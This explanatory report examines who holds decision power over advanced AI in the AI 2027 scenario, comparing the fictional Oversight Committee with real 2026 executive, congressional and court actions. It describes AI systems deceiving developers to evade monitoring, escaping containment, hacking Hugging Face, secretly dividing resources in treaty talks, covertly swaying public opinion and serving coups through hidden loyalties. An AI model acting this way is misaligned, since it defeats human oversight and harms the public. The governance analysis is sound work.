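The Oversight Committee is jointly managed by OpenBrain and the US government, and it decides whether OpenBrain may keep using its most important model. The White House wants the Committee because officials fear misaligned AI and job losses, and because they worry that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful and that its aims may differ from the country's.

The government creates the Committee by expanding the Defense Department's 2026 contract, so Congress never votes on it. Several officials join OpenBrain's leaders on the Committee. The White House tells the public that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has now established the oversight it needed. But AI 2027 mentions no seats for Congress, the courts or allied governments.

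The Committee's ten members hear the same evidence in both endings. The concerned researchers argue that Agent-4 may be misaligned and that the whole project depends on it. Others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The CEO claims to be neutral and proposes more safety training and monitoring, which would let work continue at almost full speed. The Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. Two members switching sides would reverse either result. AI 2027 does not say how the company's and the government's members vote.

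In the slowdown ending, the Committee grows in November when the President negotiates with the leaders of the five largest trailing companies. Using the Defense Production Act, the President closes their advanced AI projects and has the companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The deal depends on the leaders agreeing to accept token payments and not sue. In return, they and many of their staff join OpenBrain, so the people best placed to challenge the President in court become part of the new leadership. The Committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President.

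This group also shapes policy towards China. In December, diplomats consider a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. Engineers on both sides think they could verify an agreement, but neither government trusts the other or wants to seem to give in, so they agree on nothing. In February 2028 an AI called Safer-3 offers the President three strategies: hold back and lose the race, build enough of an advantage to defeat China, or compromise. The President consults the Committee and chooses the second. The two countries sign a treaty that summer, but their AIs negotiate it and secretly divide the resources of space between them. Safer-4, the American AI, tells the White House about the secret terms, while the public hears only about the peace treaty.

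### Safeguards inside the Committee

Before November, the Spec is vague about whose orders the AIs should follow, though it seems to put the company's leadership at the top. The Committee replaces this with clearer rules:

- Any change to the Spec needs sign-off from the full Committee.
- An order that the Committee has formally approved outranks an order from any single project leader.
- The AIs must not help anyone change the goals of future AIs without approval.
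- Committee members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of all conversations with the models. Consumers' conversations are exempt, but consumers cannot use the most powerful models anyway.

Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world for the 2028 election, but the shared logs prevent any member from getting its help in secret. Some members want the sitting government to be able to ask Safer-3 which policies people would like. The Committee eventually gives both major parties equal access, partly out of principle and partly because a member who objected might otherwise go public. The arrangement lasts until the election, even though few members support the opposition candidate.

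The rules protect Committee members from one another, but they do much less to protect people outside the Committee. In May, the public gets a smaller version of the superintelligent Safer-4, which has secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. Giving both candidates equal access doesn't protect voters from this. The members also discuss whether they need safeguards against the Committee itself becoming too power-hungry, but they mostly avoid the question because other issues are more urgent.

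### How someone could seize power

A person or small group could take over even if the AIs never develop goals of their own. Kokotajlo and colleagues think a military coup is the easiest case to imagine. Once AI-controlled drones and robots are stronger than human armies, whoever commands the AIs no longer needs soldiers willing to fight. A leader could also take over politically by replacing subordinates with loyal AIs and either denying rivals equally good advice or secretly giving them worse advice. Elections might continue, with the AIs either faking the results or shaping public opinion enough to make fraud unnecessary.

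Either method first requires control of the AIs. Company insiders could secretly train them to be loyal to a few people and have each generation pass that loyalty on to the next. A President or CEO could instead use their formal position to claim the top spot in the AIs' chain of command. If the Spec told the AIs to obey the CEO, for example, the CEO could order them to make their successors secretly loyal. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this would probably be legal, so training the AIs to follow the law might not prevent it.

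Some people in OpenBrain's new leadership fantasise about taking over the world and can justify it to themselves. An executive might want to act before the President demands the AIs' personal loyalty, while a President might reason that nobody elected the CEO. Nobody acts in November, partly because the plotters fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. OpenBrain has also gone back to AIs that reason in readable English, which makes secret loyalties much harder to hide.

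Kokotajlo and colleagues do not consider a power grab inevitable. Developers could train AIs to refuse to help with coups, share powerful capabilities widely, and allow the most dangerous uses only while many people are watching. But they doubt that the Committee could hold so much power indefinitely while leaving democratic politics mostly alone, because people would demand that it give up its power once they understood how much it had. A member who opposed a plot could alert Congress, which would have real influence if the Committee were split but could do very little if all the AIs worked against it. Kokotajlo and colleagues find both outcomes plausible, and think the members would probably have settled the matter among themselves in 2028, before outsiders could tell who had won.

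### A forecast, not a plan

The small circle of decision-makers in AI 2027 also depends on assumptions other than speed. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) keeps AI 2027's timeline but puts two American rivals only a month behind OpenBrain. Competition leads the companies to release stronger models earlier, and a mistake by one of them kills four hospital patients. Congress then requires companies to give their leading models to the Energy Department for security tests. The President later orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4, and close allies get seats on the Oversight Committee with votes on certain high-stakes decisions. This story also assumes a somewhat more competent government, so it is weak evidence about what would really happen. Still, it suggests that OpenBrain's large lead and secrecy are important reasons why so few people make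 the decisions in AI 2027.

Kokotajlo and colleagues do not endorse the Committee as a way to govern superintelligence. They describe the slowdown ending as their best guess at how people might muddle through with some luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles", not as a plan to aim for. In July 2026 they published a plan they do recommend, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls for a verified slowdown in which several companies in several countries advance slowly, and Kokotajlo wants AI companies to be open about everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. In an August interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo said that letting AIs improve themselves as fast as possible would be "a power grab" even if they stayed perfectly obedient.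 He ranked concentration of power second, after loss of control, among the problems the plan is supposed to solve.

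## Why do the company and the President start with the power to decide?

*Takeoff Forecast* estimates the speed of takeoff and doesn't address who should make decisions during it, but the speed affects who is able to take part. To influence what happens to a model like Agent-4, Congress, a court or an allied government must know that the model exists, have legal authority over it and have a practical way to make the company comply. All of this takes time to acquire. OpenBrain and the President already have most of it when takeoff begins, so the shorter the takeoff, the more of its decisions fall to them.

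Inaction also favours whoever is running the model. OpenBrain can continue its research without anyone's agreement, while people who want to stop it have to find out about it, agree on a response and enforce it.

### What the company controls

A company that trains a model sees the results first and chooses who else may use it. It can also use the model for its own research without releasing it, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2.

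By late 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating that choice. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. One option under debate was to keep future leading models for internal use only.

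Using a model only inside the company would prevent customers from misusing it but would not remove the dangers inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Unreleased models had already caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Keeping models internal would also shut out customers and independent researchers, who now find many of a model's faults after release.

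The real debate is more open than the one at OpenBrain, because both companies answered questions about it. But outsiders learned the details much as they do in *AI 2027*, from insiders who talked to a journalist. The final choice also belongs to the companies' executives, and employees told Mills they feared the executives would put profits ahead of safety.

### Disclosure duties for internal models

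Most disclosure rules for AI take effect when a company releases a model. The main exception in force in late 2026 is California's SB 53, which applies to the largest developers of leading models. They must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

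SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Agent-4's behavior could fit that definition, but OpenBrain's evidence was inconclusive, and the company would have been the first to judge whether Agent-4's behavior qualified. Fifteen days is also a long time given how fast Agent-4 works.

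Under SB 53, some officials would still have received a warning that nobody outside the inner circle gets in the story. The public would not have learned much, because the summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the detailed public report on a new model is due only when the developer makes the model available to others. The law does not let the state stop a company from using a model.

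New York and Illinois have drafted similar measures, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but New York's law does not take effect until January 2027. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines OpenAI's proposal to turn these state laws into a federal framework. OpenAI argues in the proposal that no single company should decide the pace of AI development. Yet the proposal's main new safeguard is a government evaluation before release, and the evaluators could not block a model. If they missed their deadline, the company could release it anyway.

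President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government when they planned to train a model using more than 10^26 calculations, and then to share the results of certain safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that even under this order, companies never had to run particular tests or report particular abilities. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

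The current federal arrangements are voluntary. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord in which the companies promised to adopt internal controls and hire independent auditors. A committee of each company's board would review the auditors' findings, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". It could cover internal models, but it gives the public no right to see the audits.

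### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI already had a board committee of this kind. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) describes a panel of four board members, chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Another member is Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led US Cyber Command. When OpenAI made the committee independent in September 2024, the other two members were Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left the committee that year.

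The committee can halt the release of a new AI system it finds unsafe. Kolter described this more mildly, saying the committee can do things like "request delays of model releases" until the company has reduced certain risks. He would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever used this power, because its proceedings are confidential.

In October 2025 the committee became part of OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to be satisfied before the company could adopt a new for-profit structure. OpenAI promised to put safety and security ahead of financial considerations when making decisions about them. Kolter would sit on the board of the nonprofit that controls the business, with the right to attend every meeting of the for-profit company's board and see its information on AI safety. Kolter said that the agreements largely confirmed powers the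 committee already had. They also give the committee some outside support, because OpenAI has now made commitments about it to two state governments.

This public description gives the committee a veto over releases but not over internal use. If OpenAI kept a model for its own researchers, the committee would have no release to halt. It could still ask questions and object, and its members could argue their case as directors. But a committee with only the powers described here could not have ordered OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4 for research.

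The fictional Oversight Committee has that power too, but it is less independent because OpenBrain's leaders sit on it, whereas OpenAI's chief executive has no seat on the real committee. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and a critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that the company's commitments could matter a great deal if board members took them seriously, or could turn out to be "just the words on paper". A committee that depends on the company for its information would also struggle to keep up with a takeoff, especially without its own staff.

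### What the President can do without a new law

The President has legal authority that the company lacks, but usually depends on the company for information about the models. Most of the powers in AI 2027 already exist, though several are narrower than the story might suggest.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the most important of them for AI. Under it, the President can make companies accept national defence contracts and put them ahead of other work, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. Before controlling how scarce goods are distributed in the civilian market, the President must find that they are essential to national defence and that there is no other reasonable way to meet the need. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that on a literal reading, the government could claim so much computing power that nobody outside its own project could train a leading model. Experts dispute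 whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

The Act does not let the President seize a data centre. The original version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. This helps explain why the President needs the consent of OpenBrain's rivals in the slowdown ending.

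The remaining powers also expire unless Congress renews them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), Congress extended the deadline from January to 30 September 2026. The Act had already lapsed in October and November 2025. The law firm Haynes Boone explains that agencies cannot issue new priority contracts during a lapse, though they can arguably place priority orders under some existing ones.

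While the Defense Production Act is in force, the President could use it to get information about internal models. The Biden administration relied on it for its reporting rules (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). A President could try to restore those rules and extend them to models that companies never plan to release.

The President's emergency economic powers mostly concern foreigners. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a President who declares an emergency over a largely foreign threat can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The President could use this power to stop a foreign company from buying access to an American model, but it gives no general control over what an American company does with its own model. Export controls are similarly limited. They can restrict sending technology abroad or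 sharing it with foreigners inside the United States, who might include a company's own researchers.

Contracts give the President influence over companies but no direct power to command them. In June 2026 Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or substantially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. A company that can do without government business can refuse the terms, as Anthropic did in a dispute with the Pentagon that is now in court.

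Classification lets the President limit who in government learns about a model. The same memorandum orders a classified annex, which the public and most of Congress cannot read. But the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. That can include work a company does under a defence contract, but the government cannot classify a company's own discovery just because it is alarming.

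As commander-in-chief, the President can order cyberattacks on a foreign AI project, as happens in the story, and can set rules for how the armed forces use AI. But Congress controls military funding and has the power to declare war. Being commander-in-chief also does not give the President control of private industry. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not, without authority from Congress, seize the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War.

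No existing law clearly lets a President require a licence for every powerful AI model. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the courts would quickly block such a scheme unless it had a plausible basis in statute. In the scenario, the President avoids this problem by working with OpenBrain, because a company that cooperates does not challenge the government in court.

### How the executive acted in 2026

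In practice, the Trump administration has influenced AI companies well beyond its formal powers. It did so in response to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at hacking that the company gave access only to selected partners. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the White House then blocked Anthropic from adding more partners.

In May the administration drafted an order inviting companies to submit their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Officials had negotiated over it for weeks, and Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support. Trump postponed the signing on the day of the ceremony, after calls from Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI adviser until March.

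On 2 June, Trump signed a weaker version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to design a voluntary system in which companies give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency determines which models qualify, based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence. Companies can ask for an assessment while a model is in development, but the 30-day period applies only if they plan to share the model, so it may never apply to a model they keep inside the company.

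Within two weeks, the administration went further and banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the ban in effect ended public access. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

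The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration completed the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether companies could share them with foreign governments.

On 4 October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The Vice President and the Treasury Secretary are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).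 It coordinates federal policy and reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff.

Like the fictional Oversight Committee, it brings AI policy together in a small group close to the President. But the members named in these reports all come from the executive branch, and none represents an AI company. Trump said the group would consult companies, consumers and religious organisations, but he did not announce any power to stop a company from using a model.

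The 2026 measures therefore show that a President can act quickly, mainly over who outside a company may use its models. They give much less evidence that a President can control internal research, where most of the takeoff would happen.

### For and against a fast executive

Supporters of executive action can point to dangers that leave no time for a longer process. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a model could become dangerous during training or internal use, with little notice. In 1959 the government set up a system for urgent warnings, called CRITIC. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

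The executive also has resources that companies and legislatures lack, including classified intelligence, weapons specialists and secure computers. Khan accepts that these are real advantages but notes that agencies do not yet have a workable way to share them for testing AI models. The democratic argument is that voters can remove a President but have no say over who runs Anthropic or OpenAI. In a May poll by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns about AI risks, 87% of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block the release of models that threaten national security. That is strong support for government authority, but we can't tell from it whether those voters would leave its use to the President alone.

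Many of the objections come from how the administration has used its power. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the Fable 5 decision arbitrary because it did not follow a formal test or an agreed threshold for danger. The decision also disrupted customers because it came after release, and the government's existing quarrel with Anthropic made its motive hard to judge. In May, Kahn found that the White House had not given the wider release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same scrutiny as Mythos, even though GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and the British government.

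The legal basis was doubtful too. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that export controls were poorly suited to Fable 5, partly because the Commerce Department had held that potential access to something that does not yet exist is not a release. In May 2025, the administration had also cancelled a rule that would have put model weights on the export control list. Grabow (2026) argues more broadly in *The Defense Production Act* that Presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

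Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". This matters for a takeoff because a President who decides case by case depends heavily on whoever gets through first. Agencies had negotiated the May order for weeks, but a few phone calls stopped it. Two of the callers, Musk and Zuckerberg, ran companies developing advanced AI.

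## How fast can Congress and the courts act?

Congress has authorised a war within a week of an attack, and the Supreme Court once took only 17 days from the first publication of secret documents to rule on whether newspapers could print them. In *AI 2027*, the public learns about Agent-4 about two months before superintelligence arrives, which would be enough time for either. Ordinary lawmaking is far slower. None of the main AI bills before Congress in 2026 had become law by early December, and one had been pending for longer than the nine-month takeoff in the race ending.

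| Action | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation of force against terrorists, 2001 | Attacks, 11 September | Signed, 18 September | 7 days |
| CARES Act (pandemic relief), 2020 | First Senate text, 19 March | Signed, 27 March | 8 days |
| Bank rescue, 2008 | Treasury's proposal, 20 September | Signed, 3 October | 13 days |
| Pentagon Papers (a secret history of the Vietnam War), 1971 | First article, 13 June | Supreme Court ruling, 30 June | 17 days |
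| Seizure of the steel mills, 1952 | President's order, 8 April | Supreme Court ruling, 2 June | 55 days |
| Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, 2026 | Lawsuits, 9 March | Appeals court ruling, 25 September | 200 days |
| Great American AI Act (rules for AI developers) | First draft, 4 June 2026 | Not law by early December | 6 months so far |
| AI OVERWATCH Act (limits on chip exports) | Committee vote, 21 January 2026 | Not law by early December | Over 10 months so far |

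### AI bills in 2026

Lawmakers were worried about AI well before the summer. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a House roundtable on 16 April where members of both parties voiced fears about AI. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had no faith that Congress would set common-sense limits.

The broadest attempt came on 4 June, when the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), the 269-page draft would require large developers to plan for risks before releasing a new model and to report critical safety incidents to a federal centre for AI standards. It would also override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's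 objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, drawn from the larger draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its main duties include independent audits and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). In July, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face. In response, Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the draft, pressed for rules on containing models and for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). But eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, and by 17 September House leaders had not brought any of them to the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee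 this Summer*).

The Senate got no further. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs its Commerce Committee, was negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. By mid-September the chance to act before the November election was "essentially shut" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). Two weeks later both senators confirmed that the talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

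On 29 September, the day Trump and company leaders signed their voluntary accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent. This procedure takes minutes but fails if a single senator objects, and Cruz did. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that Warner then expected Congress to stay away until after the election on 3 November. If a story like the Agent-4 leak had broken that October, most legislators would have been campaigning.

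The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further than the other bills. Common Dreams reports that it would outlaw AI capable of surpassing human cognition and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules. Companies that broke the ban could lose the right to do business, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that in November Casar called a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. That ban would cover AI that builds better AI, which is the process behind a takeoff.

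The AI OVERWATCH Act is probably closer to becoming law, but it would regulate chips, not models. Khawam (2026) explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that the Commerce Department would have to give two congressional committees 30 days' notice before letting a company sell certain advanced chips to China or another adversary. Congress could use that time to pass a resolution blocking the sale. The bill would ban exports of the most powerful chips outright.

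The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January. In July Senator Jim Banks got it into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Congress passes a defence bill every year, so sponsors often attach other measures to it. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only got through committee. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. On 1 December members of both parties were still pushing for stricter chip controls in the final bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A measure in one chamber's version can still be dropped. The Senate had passed an earlier chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, but negotiators removed it from the final defence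 bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia.

Each of these bills will lapse unless Congress passes it before a new Congress takes over on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that lapse.

This record is due more to disagreement than to procedure. In September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, argued that AI companies could regulate themselves, and Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted independent testing and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. No bill had a critical mass of support, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Even a House-passed bill on who pays for data centres' electricity failed that month, because Senate Democrats thought it too weak and blocked it,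 according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*.

Democrats won control of Congress in the November election, taking at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and if Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would still need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

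### When Congress acted within days

The quickest laws of recent decades followed disasters that everyone could see. The day after the September 11 attacks, the White House sent Congress a draft authorisation for the use of military force. Congress passed the final text two days later, by 98 votes to 0 in the Senate and 420 to 1 in the House. In 2020 the Senate took six days to agree on about $2 trillion of pandemic relief, which it passed by 96 votes to 0.

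The 2008 rescue shows how fragile such agreement can be. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal to buy up to $700 billion of bad mortgage assets. The President and the leaders of both parties backed a revised version, but the House rejected it on 29 September by 228 votes to 205. The Dow Jones index fell 777 points that day. The Senate then added unrelated measures, including a requirement for equal insurance coverage of mental illness that had been before Congress for years, and the House approved the amended bill on 3 October.

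In all three cases the executive branch wanted the law, and both parties' leaders helped to pass it. Congress also used tools it knew well when it authorised military force, lent money and sent people cheques. None of these laws required legislators to work out in two weeks how an unfamiliar technology behaved or how an inspector could tell whether it was safe.

But Congress has sometimes acted quickly. In June 2002 the telecoms company WorldCom admitted to billions of dollars of false accounting. Thirty-five days later President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a new regulator for auditors and made executives certify their companies' accounts. Congress could move that fast because it had been working on the problem since the energy company Enron collapsed the previous December. The House had already passed one bill, and a Senate committee had approved another. Legislators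 could prepare for AI in the same way. One bill before Congress, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require a "kill switch" for powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

The main drawback of acting so quickly was that Congress gave the President a great deal of discretion. The 2001 authorisation let him use force against whoever he determined was responsible for the attacks, with no end date and no list of countries. Congress did refuse a request for authority to pre-empt any future terrorism, but later presidents still used the law against groups that did not exist in 2001, including the Islamic State.

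In 2008 the Treasury's first draft of the bank rescue bill would have barred courts from reviewing its decisions. Congress added court review, an inspector general and an oversight panel, and released the money in stages. Within two weeks of the bill becoming law, the Treasury announced that it would buy shares in banks instead of concentrating on their bad assets. In December the Senate failed to pass a rescue for the car industry, but President Bush lent General Motors and Chrysler money from the bank fund.

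The CARES Act created a special inspector general to oversee its loans. When Trump signed it, he said in a signing statement that the inspector could not report to Congress about uncooperative agencies without presidential supervision. An emergency AI law would probably follow this pattern. Within a few days, Congress could authorise the President to "take necessary steps", but that would give the President even more of the decisions in *AI 2027*.

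### Hearings, subpoenas and money

Congress does not need a new law to investigate. A committee can call witnesses and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. The chair usually decides whether to issue one, so minority members have to rely on persuasion. In August 2026 Casar and dozens of colleagues wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' escapes. Casar said the companies' executives left most of the questions unanswered. The two companies did receive subpoenas in October, but from the Federal Trade Commission (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The commission's chairman sits on Trump's AI task force.

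Democrats will control the committees from January 2027, and Senator Ed Markey has joked about how many subpoenas they will issue, but it is less clear which committees will issue them. A guide the Future of Life Institute published in May lists 15 committees with authority over some part of AI policy. The chair of the Senate's homeland security committee can issue a subpoena without the other party's consent, and Cruz was seeking the same power at Commerce. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, has not ruled out a single select committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their jurisdiction.

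The committees are also short of staff. Lenhart (2026), in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, reports that they have just over half as many staff as at their peak in the early 1990s. Lenhart blames the shortage for shallow investigations, which consist of a letter, a press release and a partisan hearing when they should involve interviews and document requests. An inquiry into Agent-4 would need staff who could question the company's technical evidence.

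A scandal at Nvidia in the autumn of 2026 shows roughly how fast Congress can move when members of both parties are keen. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American officials believed a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang gave a closed-door interview to two House committees on 1 December and testified at a Senate hearing two days later, five weeks after the report (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Records of government decisions took longer to come out. On 19 November the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licence data showing that officials had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, but the data ran only to 11 May, six months earlier.

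If a witness refuses to cooperate, enforcing a subpoena often takes longer than a year-long takeoff would. Congress can refer the witness for prosecution, but the Justice Department, which answers to the President, decides whether to bring charges. Congress can also sue. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021 after litigation. Either chamber could in theory arrest a defiant witness itself, but neither has done so since the 1930s. A company with the President's support, as OpenBrain has in the scenario, could delay until the takeoff was over.

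Congress's control of federal spending gives it more power over the government than over a private company. Legislators could refuse to fund the Defense Department's contract with OpenBrain, and the leak in the story comes in October, just after the federal budget year begins, when Congress often hasn't finished its spending bills. But a new restriction on spending needs the President's signature like any other law. A company with plenty of private investors might also manage without the contract.

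Informal pressure can work faster. According to Khawam, the State Department tells congressional committees about planned arms sales about 20 to 40 days before it gives formal notice. If a committee's chair or senior minority member objects, the department generally waits and negotiates. Formal resolutions have been much less useful. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 since the 1970s to block arms sales, and none has stopped a sale, largely because the President can veto them. The informal system works because officials must eventually bring each sale to Congress. No similar rule requires a company or the White House to tell Congress before using a new model for AI research.

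Secrecy weakens all these tools, since a committee cannot demand a document about a model it has never heard of. Briefing a few members in secret does not solve the problem. In July 2003 the Bush administration briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, about a programme that monitored Americans' communications without warrants. Rockefeller wrote to the Vice President that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate the programme without consulting his staff, which the rules of the briefing forbade. Most of Congress learned about the programme from the *New York Times* in December 2005. A senator briefed on Agent-3 under the same rules would have to evaluate a harder technical problem in much less time.

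### What a court needs before it can act

Judges cannot open an investigation on their own. Someone has to sue, and that person must have standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court could remedy. A fear of future harm is usually too speculative. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was likely to intercept their own messages. The evidence they needed was secret, and Edward Snowden's leaks began to reveal the extent of the surveillance only a little over three months later. A citizen who sued over Agent-4 would face both problems, because the harm would not have happened yet and OpenBrain would hold the evidence.

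Companies, employees and state governments can show an injury more easily. In September 2026, Florida went to court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Lawsuits can also obstruct a slowdown. That same month, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies were illegally coordinating a slowdown. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had just pledged to slow down. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) covers both cases.

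The plaintiff also needs a law that the defendant is breaking. No federal statute sets how much evidence of misalignment should stop a company from using its own model, so the plaintiff would have to rely on general laws on negligence, consumer protection or public nuisance. Finally, judges often defer to the executive on national security. They rarely have the expertise to second-guess a claim that something is dangerous, and the government can ask them to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. Excluding that evidence sometimes ends the case.

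Where a case meets these conditions, the courts can be very fast. On 8 April 1952 President Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The companies went to court that night. A trial judge ruled against Truman on 29 April, and four days later the Supreme Court agreed to take the case without waiting for the appeals court to decide it. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three on 2 June. The owners had clearly suffered an injury, and the question was whether the President could take their property without authority from Congress, which had considered and rejected giving him such a power in 1947. The strike began as soon as the government returned the mills and lasted more than seven weeks.

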